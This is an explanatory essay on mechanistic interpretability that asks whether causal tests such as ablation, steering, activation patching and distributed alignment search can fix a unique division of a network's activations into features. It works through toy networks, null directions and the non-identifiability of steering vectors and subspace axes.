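# Can causal effects single out one way to divide a neural network's activations into features?

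## Why similarity leaves many decompositions, and what a causal test adds

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on. The numbers a layer holds for a given input are its activations. A layer of 768 units holds 768 numbers, so each possible list of activations is a point in a 768-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. A direction in that space is a way of changing the activations in fixed proportions, such as raising unit 3 by two parts and lowering unit 40 by one. A subspace is the set of points reachable from the origin by combining a few chosen directions. Each unit's axis is also a direction, though not necessarily an interesting one.

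Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out from such numbers how a trained network does what it does. Researchers usually call the parts they look for "features". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word both for an internal part of the network, such as a direction in activation space, and for a property of the input, such as a curve in a picture. Philosophers call the internal part the vehicle and the property it stands for the content. A feature decomposition is a way of dividing an activation space into separate variables, each meant to be one feature in the vehicle sense.

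There are infinitely many ways to divide a network's activations into features, and many of them fit the recorded activations equally well. One remedy is the causal efficacy criterion, which keeps a feature only if changing it inside the network changes the output. If there is a prediction about how the output should change, the result should also match that prediction.

### Grouping points and dividing the space

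"Finding features" can mean two things. A researcher may sort activation points into clusters of nearby points, or may look for coordinates, which are variables that have a value at every point, so that two points can differ in one variable and agree in all the rest. Clusters are roughly like the districts of a city, and coordinates are like its latitude and longitude. An address's district is a single label, so no part of it can change while the rest stays fixed, as latitude can change while longitude stays the same. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *Interpreting Neural Networks Through the Polytope Lens*, which proposes studying networks region by region, one participant accordingly describes clustering as "a non-decompositional approach".

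Both jobs have the same difficulty, which four points are enough to show. Suppose a layer of two units produces the activations (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), the corners of a unit square, and we want to sort them into two clusters. The usual score for a clustering is the sum of the squared distances from each point to its cluster's average, and a lower score is better.

- Left against right: the average of each pair lies halfway up its side, every point is ½ away from it, and the total is 4 × ¼ = 1.0.
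- Top against bottom: the same arithmetic, and again 1.0.
- One diagonal pair against the other: both averages fall in the centre of the square, every point has a squared distance of ½, and the total is 2.0.

Grouping three corners together and leaving one alone gives a score of 1.33. The score therefore rules out the diagonal and lopsided clusterings, but left/right and top/bottom tie exactly. Adding a thousand more activations, divided equally among the four corners, would not break the tie.

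The ambiguity is worse for variables than for clusterings. Principal component analysis, a standard way to choose axes from data, picks the directions along which the points vary most. These four points have a variance of ¼ in every direction, so every pair of perpendicular axes does equally well. This leaves infinitely many tied coordinate systems, compared with two tied clusterings.

Real activations are rarely so symmetrical, so a similarity measure will usually rank one division best. But which one it ranks best depends on the scale of each axis. Suppose the second unit's activations double and every weight applied to them halves. The network still computes exactly what it did before, but the square has become a tall rectangle. This breaks the tie, because top/bottom still has an error of 1.0 while left/right now has an error of 4.0.

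How the later layers use the four points is a separate fact. If they use only the horizontal coordinate, the left/right division is the one that matters to the output. If the network outputs "true" at (0,0) and (1,1) and "false" at the other two corners, the diagonal division matches its behaviour, even though it had the worst score.

### Clusters as carriers of representation

Philosophers of connectionism, the study of the mind through neural network models, came to require causal effects through work on clusters. An older approach treated each unit in a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) as representing some small property of the input. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, calls this the microfeatural assumption and objects that, under it, the properties are long disjunctions, adding a unit changes the content of every pattern in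 the layer, and two networks that do the same job rarely represent the same things. Shea proposes instead that clusters of points in a hidden layer carry representation. Shea (2007), in *Content and Its Vehicles in Connectionist Systems*, restates this proposal.

Shea's main argument starts from the fact that a trained network can often classify inputs that were not in its training data. The activation such an input produces is a new list of numbers, and nothing at that level of description connects it with what the network learned. But the activation often falls into a cluster that formed during training, so a description in terms of clusters can show that the network is doing the same thing again. Shea's example is NETtalk, a network that converts spelling into speech sounds. Its hidden layer separated vowels from consonants, although nobody had given it that distinction as a target. Shea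 also argues that nearness matters because points close together are similar starting points for the next layer, whatever the weights are. That seems right, but as he recognises, distant points need not be processed differently, since the weights may bring them together.

Clusters also seemed to offer a way to compare networks. As Shea recounts, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell trained networks to sort 627 samples from the Munsell Book of Color into five colours, using four input encodings and from one to ten hidden units. For each network, they ranked all pairs of samples by the distance between their hidden activations, then compared the rankings across networks. The rankings agreed closely among networks with at least three hidden units, although the weights showed no obvious resemblance.

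Paul Churchland used the result to answer a challenge from Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore, who had asked him to explain how networks with different numbers of units could represent the same thing. He argued that a point gets its content from its position relative to the other meaningful points, together with its causal ties to the world, and that its position relative to the axes doesn't matter. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), Fodor and Lepore object that similarity, unlike identity, is always similarity in some respect, and that it can matter a great deal which. For example, a landscape with a hungry tiger in it is very similar to the same landscape without one, but the tiger's presence matters.

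Their dispute was about meaning, but the tiger example also applies to vehicles, the activations that carry meaning. Two activations may be far apart with no effect downstream, or very close and still produce different outputs.

Laakso and Cottrell's measure also cannot distinguish one choice of axes from another, because rotating all the activations of a layer together leaves every distance unchanged. Something is "identifiable up to" a transformation when the evidence fixes it except for changes of that kind. A full table of distances identifies an arrangement of points up to rotation, reflection and a shift of the whole, while a ranking of distances leaves the overall scale open as well. Close agreement between two colour networks is therefore good evidence that they arrange the colours alike, but no evidence for any particular set of variables.

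Shea saw part of the problem and suggested "processing topography analysis", which moves each point of the hidden layer's space slightly, records how much the next layer's response changes, and redraws the clusters where the response jumps. *Polytopes as Vehicles of Informational Content in Feedforward Neural Networks* (Azhar, 2014) defines the regions entirely by their effect. *Representation in Neural Networks* (Townsend, 2023) gives an example with two hidden units and an output of tanh(2h₁ + 3h₂ + 0.3). The output is positive on one side of a straight line and negative on the other, and two activations on the same side belong together however far apart they are.

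Another worry is whether a cluster or a region can cause anything, since the next layer multiplies particular numbers by particular weights, and those numbers seem to produce all the effects. Shea regards this as the familiar puzzle about levels of description, which arises for any computational system, including an ordinary computer, whose 0s and 1s raise the same question about its voltages. Townsend objects that networks transform specific activation patterns, not regions, but suggests that every point in a region could be a vehicle with the same content. This works, but it treats any differences inside a region as if they carried no content. Variables avoid the worry more easily, because an experimenter can give one variable a new value, leave the others unchanged, and let the rest of the network run.

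### Three causal tests on one small network

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) note in *Causal Abstraction* that a network's weights and activation functions already account for everything it does, but people lack a simpler causal account that is still true of the network. The paper also brings the main tests that researchers use, ablation, steering and interchange interventions, into one mathematical framework. These tests differ a good deal in strength, as a network small enough to check by hand shows.

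The network comes from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and it should answer "true" only when both are true. The hidden layer has two units:

h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

The output is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, and the answer is "true" if that number is above zero.

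| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

The four hidden activations are again the corners of the unit square, rotated by 20 degrees, so similarity produces the same ties as before. Suppose someone proposes the obvious decomposition, in which h₁ carries the first input and h₂ carries the second.

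Ablation is the weakest test. The experimenter removes a component, by setting it to zero or to its average value, and checks whether the output changes. On the input (1,1), setting h₁ to zero lowers the output to −0.52, which changes the answer to "false". Setting h₂ to zero also changes the answer. Both units pass the test, but so do the infinitely many other directions whose removal lowers the output by more than 0.08. A successful ablation shows that the output depends on a component, but not what the component's different values stand for.

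Steering adds a chosen amount of some direction to the activations and compares the resulting change with a prediction. If h₁ carries the first input, raising it on the input (0,1) should change the answer to "true". Raising h₁ from −0.34 to 1.34 gives an output of 0.48, which is "true". The same increase on (0,0) gives −0.12, which is "false", as expected when only the first input is on. Both results support the proposal that h₁ carries the first input.

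The proposal is still wrong, and it passed the test because the push was so large. h₁ never exceeds 0.94 on any input. An experimenter who can choose the size of the push can drive the layer into states it never reaches by itself, where many directions will produce the desired answer.

An interchange intervention, which many researchers call activation patching, removes that freedom. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the base, while setting some of its activations to the values they take on another input, the source. Take (0,1) as the base and (1,1) as the source. If h₁ carries the first input, importing its value from the source should make the network behave as if both inputs were on and answer "true". But the imported value is 0.60, so the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, and the network answers "false".

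That is a clear counterexample, but swapping h₁ gives the predicted answer in the other fifteen of the sixteen possible pairings of a base with a source. Swapping h₂ also gives the predicted answer in fifteen of the sixteen. A decomposition that is 20 degrees off therefore scores 94 per cent, which would look like a success in a large network.

### Algorithms, alignment maps and distributed alignment search

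An interchange intervention is only as informative as the prediction it tests. That prediction comes from a high-level algorithm, a small causal model with named intermediate variables, proposed as a description of what the network computes. In the algorithm for the network above, a variable V₁ copies the first input, V₂ copies the second, and the output is "V₁ and V₂". This algorithm is almost trivial, but it is useful because it provides two places to intervene.

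An alignment map connects the algorithm to the network. It is an invertible function that expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates and assigns some of those coordinates to variables of the algorithm. It must be invertible so that, after changing a coordinate, the experimenter can convert the result back into ordinary activations and run the remaining layers.

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when matching interventions on the two give matching results, for every input and every intervention that the map covers. Intervening on the network and then translating the outcome into the algorithm's terms must give the same result as translating the intervention first and carrying it out on the algorithm. Large networks hardly ever achieve this perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions for which the network's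 output matches the algorithm's.

Earlier work had mostly looked for alignments by trying out groups of neurons one after another. Geiger and colleagues replace that search with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of the activations by gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections that also trains networks. On the small network it would go like this:

1. Fix the network and the algorithm; neither changes from here on. Choose the layer and the number of dimensions for each variable, in this case one for V₁ and one for V₂.
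2. Start from an arbitrary angle and rotate (h₁, h₂) by it into new coordinates (y₁, y₂).
3. Run a base and a source, say (0,1) and (1,1), and rotate both hidden activations.
4. Put the source's y₁ in place of the base's y₁, rotate back, and finish the run.
5. Compare the output with what the algorithm gives after the same swap on V₁, and adjust the angle slightly so as to reduce the mismatch. Repeat over many pairs and for both variables.

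Rotating by −20 degrees undoes the rotation that the weights introduced, so y₁ equals the first input and y₂ the second. The base now has coordinates (0,1) and the source (1,1). Replacing the base's y₁ with the source's gives (1,1). Rotating back gives hidden activations of 0.60 and 1.28, and the output is 0.08, "true", as predicted. All sixteen pairings give the predicted output, so the IIA is 100 per cent. The earlier failure was due to the choice of axes and was not evidence against the algorithm.

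Geiger and colleagues also applied DAS to trained networks. In one task, the input is two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. An algorithm that first computes whether each pair matches reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer. The best alignment from a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 0.60, and the neuron-by-neuron alignments closest to the learned rotations reached at most 0.73. Another algorithm stores the identity of the first object and does the rest in the final step. It solves the task equally well, but its IIA never exceeded 0.55 (chance is 0.50).

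These scores somewhat overstate the result, since they are the best of three runs and come from the training examples. Even so, the gap between 1.00 and 0.55 is large, and inputs and outputs alone could not have revealed it, because both algorithms always give the same answers. The causal test can therefore rule out a description that fits the network's behaviour, and it can show that the natural axes of a layer are the wrong ones.

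The method uses a rotation partly for convenience. Geiger and colleagues remark that it would make sense with any invertible, differentiable map, but would be harder to implement efficiently. The choice matters a lot because, by a later theorem, a network can be fitted to any algorithm under fairly broad conditions if the map is unrestricted.

Unlike DAS, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need an algorithm to start from. It learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary of directions. One part computes how strongly each entry is present in a given activation, training pushes nearly all of those strengths to zero, and another part adds up the directions that remain. In the basic version, the training target is a faithful copy with few active entries. Training does not use the network's output, so a researcher tests the entries afterwards by ablation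 or steering. The dictionary usually has more entries than the layer has dimensions, so the entries cannot all vary independently as true coordinates would. There is also no single dictionary to find. Williams and colleagues describe feature splitting, in which an experimenter's settings determine whether a feature appears whole or as several finer ones, with no principled basis for preferring either result. Even with the settings fixed, changing the seed (the random starting point of a training run) changes many of the entries.

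Causal tests narrow the choice of decomposition, but they don't reduce it to one even in the two-unit network. The test only requires the output to be on the correct side of zero, so any rotation between about −23 and −14 degrees gets all sixteen swaps right, and −20 is just the tidiest of these. Comparing exact outputs would remove the remaining ambiguity in a network this simple. Larger networks have more dimensions to rotate, more layers to search, and usually more than one plausible algorithm to test. How many decompositions pass a given causal test? Do they differ only trivially, such as in the order of their variables, or enough to imply different computations in the same network?

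## What causal effects do fix, and the directions they leave free

Causal effects fully determine which activations of a layer are equivalent. Two activations are equivalent if the rest of the network produces the same output from either one in every context, where the context is everything else that the later layers receive. In a language model, later layers combine the activation at one word with the activations at earlier words, so two activations that lead to the same next word in one sentence may lead to different words in another, in which case they are not equivalent.

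Every activation is equivalent to itself, equivalence holds in both directions, and if a is equivalent to b and b to c, then a is equivalent to c. Any relation with these properties divides a space into non-overlapping classes in exactly one way. This partition doesn't depend on a choice of distance, axes or number of clusters. In the earlier example, doubling one unit's activations and halving the weights applied to them changed the ranking of clusterings. It doesn't change this partition, because each point keeps the same effects when it moves and so stays in the same class.

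The researcher still has to choose which output to compare. The two-unit "and" network gave a different number for each of its four inputs, so comparing those numbers puts its hidden activations into four classes. Comparing the answers "true" and "false" instead gives two classes, one with three activations and the other with one, which is one of the lopsided groupings that similarity ruled out.

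On the unrotated square, if the later layers depend only on the first coordinate, the partition is left/right, which breaks the tie between the two best clusterings. If they compute the exclusive or ("xor"), which is 1 when exactly one coordinate is 1, the partition is the diagonal split, which ranked worst by similarity. Stretching, rotating or shearing the square would not make that split the best by similarity, because the result is always a parallelogram, on which the diagonal split's error equals the sum of the other two splits' errors.

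### Grouping states by their effects

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, use the same kind of partition to find what in an image causes a behaviour. In their main example, an image may contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. Horizontal bars make the behaviour more likely. Vertical bars don't, but they predict it just as well, because a hidden coin toss puts them in the image and separately makes the behaviour more likely. Adding a vertical bar by hand doesn't affect the coin toss, so it doesn't make the behaviour more likely. Grouping images by what they predict therefore separates some images that have the same effect, whereas grouping them by their effect gives only two classes, with and without a horizontal bar. Similarly, if a network has a path around the layer, part of the layer's activation may track the output without contributing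 to it.

Their Causal Coarsening Theorem shows that, in almost all systems of this kind, each causal class is a union of predictive classes. A researcher can therefore learn the predictive classes from recordings, intervene with one member of each, and merge the classes that have the same effect.

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, drop the assumption that the researcher knows which behaviour to look for. In their simulated experiment on 100 neurons, a horizontal bar in the image made one group fire in a joint pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar made the same group fire in a 30 Hz rhythm with the same probability. A second group had a strong rhythm of its own half the time, whatever the image. Clustering the recordings by similarity would split each true class in two by whether this irrelevant rhythm was present. Their algorithm instead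 clusters images by their estimated effects and recordings by their estimated causes. From 10,000 images, it recovered the four kinds of image and the four kinds of response. They also prove that the resulting partition is the coarsest description that loses no causal information.

*Unsupervised Discovery of El Nino Using Causal Feature Learning on Microlevel Climate Data* (Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues, 2016) applied the approach to real data on winds and sea temperatures over the equatorial Pacific. The method identified El Niño and La Niña as classes without information about their past occurrences. Clustering the temperatures alone, or the temperatures and winds together, did not find El Niño. The data were observational, so the result supports grouping states by their relation to another variable more than it establishes causes.

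In language models, too, the direction that best separates the activations may be a poor guide to causal effects. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tests Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on conflicting instructions, such as to write in plain text and in a data format. It reports that steering along the direction that best separated the activations reached a success score of only 0.156 and made the model refuse or repeat itself. Steering along an average of the directions that several linear classifiers had learned reached 0.530, so this direction had the better causal result even though it separated the activations less well.

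When a network's outputs are real numbers, exact equivalence is so strict that almost every activation may have a class to itself. Chalupka and colleagues accept that their classes may be barely coarser than the raw states. If small differences in effect are allowed, the division is no longer unique. Activation a may be close enough to b, and b to c, while a and c are too far apart, so someone has to decide where to cut. Trained language models may have natural places to do so. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found regions of activation space where small changes hardly affect the output, with high sensitivity at the borders. The regions became more distinct with training and with model size. A region is not necessarily a whole class, though, because two distant regions may have the same effect, just as exclusive or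 gives the same output for (0, 0) and (1, 1).

### Four states, three pairs of variables

Suppose the network now outputs a different word for each corner of the square. The partition then puts each corner in its own class. But a feature decomposition consists of variables, and the partition does not determine them.

| State | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ xor x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
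| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any two of the last three columns identify the state, so two binary variables can describe the four states in three ways: (x₁, x₂), (x₁, x₁ xor x₂) and (x₂, x₁ xor x₂). Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, defines a factorization of a set as a collection of partitions such that, however one part is chosen from each, the chosen parts have exactly one element in common. A set of four elements has these three factorizations and a trivial one, which is a single variable with four values.

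All three pairs satisfy the causal efficacy criterion. If an experimenter changes either variable of a pair while holding the other fixed, the network always produces a different word. An algorithm that stores x₁ and x₁ xor x₂ and then looks up the word also predicts every interchange intervention correctly, as long as the alignment map uses the same two variables. Its interchange intervention accuracy is therefore 100 per cent, as is that of the algorithms for the other two pairs.

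The effect of a variable can also differ between pairs that share it. Setting x₁ to 1 from state A moves the network to state C if the other variable is x₂, which stays at 0, but to state D if the other variable is x₁ xor x₂, which also stays at 0. The effect of changing x₁ is therefore undefined until we specify what stays fixed, and that depends on the rest of the decomposition, even when we test features one at a time.

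The number of alternatives grows quickly with the number of states. With eight states and three binary variables, there are 40,320 ways to assign the states to the combinations of values. Dividing by the 6 orders of the variables and the 8 ways of exchanging their 0s and 1s leaves 840 factorizations. With sixteen states and four binary variables, there are about 54 billion. Garrabrant's counts, which include variables with more than two values, are 1,681 for eight states and over 181 billion for sixteen.

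Chalupka and colleagues offer a condition that can single out one way of splitting a cause into variables. In their simulated experiment, the horizontal bar is a cause of the pulse in its own right, because the chance of a pulse is the same whether or not the image also has a vertical bar. The exclusive or of the two bars has no such effect of its own. Its value is the same for an image with no bars as for an image with both. But with no bars the neurons never show the pulse or the rhythm, and with both bars they may show either, both or neither, so no way of sorting the responses into two groups gives the two images the same probabilities. The condition therefore favours "horizontal" and "vertical" as the variables.

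It does so only because the responses are uncertain. If each bar always produced its response, images with neither bar or both bars would give neither response or both, and images with one bar would give exactly one. The exclusive or of the bars would then control the exclusive or of the responses as reliably as the horizontal bar controls the pulse. The computation from a layer's activations to the network's output is normally deterministic, so when four states lead to four different words, all three pairs of variables meet the condition.

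Philosophers of causation have studied a general version of the problem. Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, starts from a result by Peter Spirtes that two sets of variables, each translatable into the other, can describe the same causal system equally well. This suggests that no set is the correct one. Eberhardt extends the result to linear structural equation models and asks how far interventions, or a preference for simpler systems, could help choose between them. James Woodward, by contrast, assumes that some variables are better than others for causal analysis and defends several criteria for choosing them.

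The four states show what such a criterion could add. Suppose the output is the number 2x₁ + x₂ instead of a word. Raising x₁ while holding x₂ fixed always adds 2, but raising x₁ while holding x₁ xor x₂ fixed adds 3 from state A and 1 from state B. Someone who wants each variable to have a constant effect will therefore prefer (x₁, x₂). This preference is reasonable, but the other pairs predict the output just as accurately. If the outputs are four unrelated words, there are no numerical differences to compare, so the preference can't select a pair.

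### A subspace without a preferred basis

With continuous variables, there are infinitely many alternatives. Suppose that a layer has three units and that the later layers use them only through two numbers:

r₁ = h₁ + h₃

r₂ = h₂

In matrix notation this is r = Wh, where the rows of W are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). Scaling and adding these rows gives a plane, the row space of W. Assume also that any two different values of r lead to different outputs in at least one context. Two activations are then equivalent exactly when they have the same r₁ and r₂, and this equivalence fixes the plane.

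It does not fix the two rows, which are only one basis for the plane. Another researcher may use s₁ = r₁ + r₂ and s₂ = r₁ − r₂, whose rows are (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1). Each of these variables can change while the other stays fixed, and each affects the output. They lose no information, because half their sum is r₁ and half their difference is r₂. In general, any invertible matrix A gives another set of variables, AWh, if the description of the later layers begins by undoing A. Rotating the axes within the plane is a special case. In *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, Srinivas makes the same point about more complex invertible transformations, which can make a representation unintelligible without changing what the model does.

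The direction (1, 0, −1) is perpendicular to the plane. Moving along it raises h₁ and lowers h₃ by the same amount, which changes neither r₁ nor r₂, so it is a null direction. Real networks have null directions too. GPT-2, an early language model, subtracts the average of an activation's units from each unit before any later component uses the activation, so raising all the units equally doesn't change the output.

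### What null directions do to steering vectors

A steering vector is the direction that researchers add to the activations when they steer a model. The causal efficacy criterion rejects a null direction n as a feature, since moving along n has no effect. It doesn't reject mixtures. If v is a steering vector and α is the strength of the push, then

W(h + αv + αn) = W(h + αv) + αWn = W(h + αv),

because Wn is zero. The vectors v and v + n steer identically, at every strength and from every starting point. Causal tests can therefore identify a steering vector at most up to null directions. If there are a thousand independent null directions, there is a thousand-dimensional family of vectors with exactly the same effect.

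Members of the family can point in very different directions. The usual measure of similarity between directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose the output depends only on the first of two units. Then the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) steer the output identically, although their cosine is 0. The vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2) also steer it identically, although their cosine is −0.6.

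This freedom is harmless if the vector is only used for steering, but it matters if the vector is also used to measure how strongly a feature is present. At the activation (0, 5), the component along (1, 0) is 0, while the component along (1, 1) is about 3.5. A monitor that used the second vector would show a strong feature that does not contribute to the output. Mixing in null directions can also make interchange interventions misleading. Using the shortest vector in each family would settle the choice, but this requires knowing the null directions, and which vector is shortest depends on the scale of each unit.

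*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of situation in general terms. When the available interactions with a model can't distinguish between several hypotheses, those hypotheses form an equivalence class, and the evidence may identify the class without showing which hypothesis in it is correct. The paper's running example is a model's refusal of requests. A successful intervention supports the claim that intervening at that place changes refusal under the tested conditions, but it doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism.

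### How much freedom language models leave

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, apply the argument to language models. The later layers of these models are not linear, so the proof uses the Jacobian in place of W. The Jacobian is the matrix that gives the change in each output for a small change in each unit. The proof covers only this approximation, and it needs at least one direction that the Jacobian sends to zero. Such a direction need not exist, because a language model scores tens of thousands of possible next words and has only a few thousand units per layer, so its output could in principle respond to every direction.

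Venkatesh and Kurapath also ran experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, v was the average difference in middle-layer activations across 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. Classifiers scored the steered text for the trait. They measured differences in these scores with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation, and counted anything below 0.2 as equivalent.

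| What they compared with v | Cohen's d |
|---|---|
| v plus a random perpendicular direction, ten draws | average of about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen |
| v plus each of 50 random perpendicular directions | 0.08 to 0.29, depending on trait and model |
| The direction along which the activations varied most | up to 0.25 |
| v plus a perpendicular direction, on three sets of prompts | up to about 0.7 |

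Most of these differences are small, but three of the ten combinations of trait and model exceed the paper's own threshold in the second comparison, and two of the ten do in the third. The values near 0.7 are for truthfulness and agreeableness on the ordinary prompts, and Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute them to noisy classifiers.

The most striking case was the third comparison, sentiment in Llama. The two ways of extracting a vector produced directions with a cosine of −0.54, yet the trait scores differed by a Cohen's d of only 0.19. This could be a real instance of (1, 2) and (1, −2). However, Cohen's d here compares the two steered outputs with each other, so two vectors that both had little effect on sentiment would also get similar scores.

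A finer comparison shows that the perpendicular directions were not null. Venkatesh and Kurapath also measured logits, the numbers a language model assigns to the possible next words, this time with perpendicular directions as long as v. Adding a null direction would not have changed the logits. For formality, steering Llama with v moved the logits by a distance of 119, and adding the perpendicular direction moved them 64 from there. In Qwen, the distances were 44 and 41. For truthfulness in Qwen, they were 113 and 118, so the perpendicular direction moved the logits further than v had.

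Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that these shifts were only 0.47 to 0.73 times as large as the shifts from replacing v with a random vector. But replacing v both removes its effect and adds the random vector's effect. If the two effects are roughly perpendicular, the distance for formality in Llama should be √(119² + 64²) ≈ 135 by Pythagoras' theorem, and the measured distance was 137. The perpendicular directions therefore seem to have been about as disruptive as any other random direction.

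The paper's estimate of the size of the null space has a similar weakness. Over 200 prompts, Llama's activations varied appreciably along only about 60 of 4,096 directions, and Qwen's along 116 to 139 of 2,048. Venkatesh and Kurapath treat the remaining directions as having no effect. But pushing activations along a direction in which they rarely vary may still have a large effect. Also, if each prompt contributed one activation, 200 prompts could show variation along at most 199 directions in any network. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not directly check whether the estimated null space matches the one in their proof.

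The experiments do support the narrower claim that many different vectors have nearly the same effect on a trait score. This is expected if the score depends mainly on one direction, because a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional layer typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any given direction. The score is a coarse output, so far more interventions are equivalent in their effect on it than in their effect on the logits.

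Averages over prompts can also hide differences. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built steering vectors for 36 behaviours from seven types of prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, and no type of prompt was clearly better on average. But their effects on individual test questions agreed much less, and were negatively correlated for some pairs of prompt types. These vectors are not equivalent in every context, so their differences can't consist only of null directions.

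Perpendicular vectors that produce the same behaviour may still work through a single direction. If one direction d controls the behaviour, any vector with a positive component along d will steer it. The squared components of perpendicular unit vectors along d can add up to at most 1, so up to a hundred such vectors can each have a component of 0.1, and each will work if added at ten times the strength needed for d. In other cases, more than one direction is effective. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several independent directions that control refusal, and showed that two directions can be perpendicular without being independent under intervention.

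Steering with the difference between two vectors can help distinguish these cases. If the vectors share one effective direction and have equal components along it, their difference is a null direction for that behaviour, so steering along it doesn't change the behaviour. But if a behaviour occurs whenever either of two units is high, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) both produce it, and so does their difference, (1, −1), because it raises the first unit.

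## Rotating the axes inside a causally effective subspace

After a researcher has set aside the null directions and found a subspace that carries a variable's effect, the choice of axes inside that subspace is still open. Interchange interventions on the whole subspace can't single out one set of axes, because they give exactly the same result whichever axes are chosen.

A formula for the swap shows why. Let Q be a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace. Multiplying an activation h by Qᵀ, the transpose of Q, gives its k coordinates along these axes, and multiplying the coordinates by Q converts them back into a point in activation space. The product QQᵀh is the projection of h, the part of it that lies in the subspace. The swap removes this part from the base activation and inserts the corresponding part of the source activation:

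h_new = h_base − QQᵀh_base + QQᵀh_source

Rotating the axes within the subspace replaces Q with QR, where R is a k × k rotation matrix. The new projection is

(QR)(QR)ᵀ = QRRᵀQᵀ = QQᵀ,

because Rᵀ undoes R. The axes enter the formula only through the projection, so the new activation is the same, and so is everything the network computes from it. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is therefore the same for all choices of axes. The argument assumes nothing about the later layers, however nonlinear they are.

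Distributed alignment search (DAS) also leaves the axes within its subspace free to rotate. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the formula to save computation, learning only the k vectors instead of a full rotation of the layer. It tests subspaces of 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions in the 4,096-dimensional layers of the language model Llama2-7B, and finds that larger ones, such as 512 or 2,048, work better for most of the variables studied. A rotation within 512 dimensions has 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 independent angles, and none of them affects the score. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) extends DAS to also learn how many dimensions to use for each variable. During training, the method gives each axis a weight between 0 and 1, so the choice of axes matters. But it rounds the weights to 0 or 1 for the evaluation, so rotating the selected axes among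 themselves again leaves the score unchanged.

For example, suppose the base activation is (1, 0, 5), the source activation is (0, 2, 7), and the subspace consists of the first two coordinates.

| What the experimenter swaps | New activation |
|---|---|
| Both original axes | (0, 2, 5) |
| Both diagonals, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 | (0, 2, 5) |
| The first original axis only | (0, 0, 5) |
| The diagonal (1, 1)/√2 only | (1.5, 0.5, 5) |

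Along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, the base has the coordinate 1/√2 and the source has 2/√2, so swapping this coordinate adds 0.5 to each of the first two entries. Swapping the coordinate along the other diagonal subtracts 1.5 from the first entry and adds 1.5 to the second. Together, the two swaps give (0, 2, 5), as before.

The single-axis swaps give different activations. If the later layers produce a different output for each pair of values in the subspace, both swaps change the output, so both axes satisfy the causal efficacy criterion. Choosing the axis with the larger effect doesn't single one out, because which effect is larger depends on the inputs. Only the diagonal swap changes the output when the source is (1, 2, 7), and only the first-axis swap does when the source is (0, 1, 7).

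The axes can be rotated freely only inside the subspace of a single variable. In the two-unit "and" network, DAS gave each input its own one-dimensional subspace, so rotating the axes too far mixed the two inputs and lowered the IIA. If the algorithm had a single variable that recorded both inputs, that variable would take up the whole hidden layer, and every rotation would give an IIA of 100 per cent.

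### Whole blocks as the stable units

Some coordinate changes other than rotations also leave whole-subspace interventions intact. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) ask which changes do so when each variable of a high-level algorithm has its own group of coordinates, or block. Some methods, such as independent subspace analysis, which looks for statistically independent groups of coordinates, can recover blocks without fixing the coordinates inside them. Such blocks are called "block-identifiable", and the paper examines whether the remaining freedom to change coordinates within them alters the meaning of an intervention.

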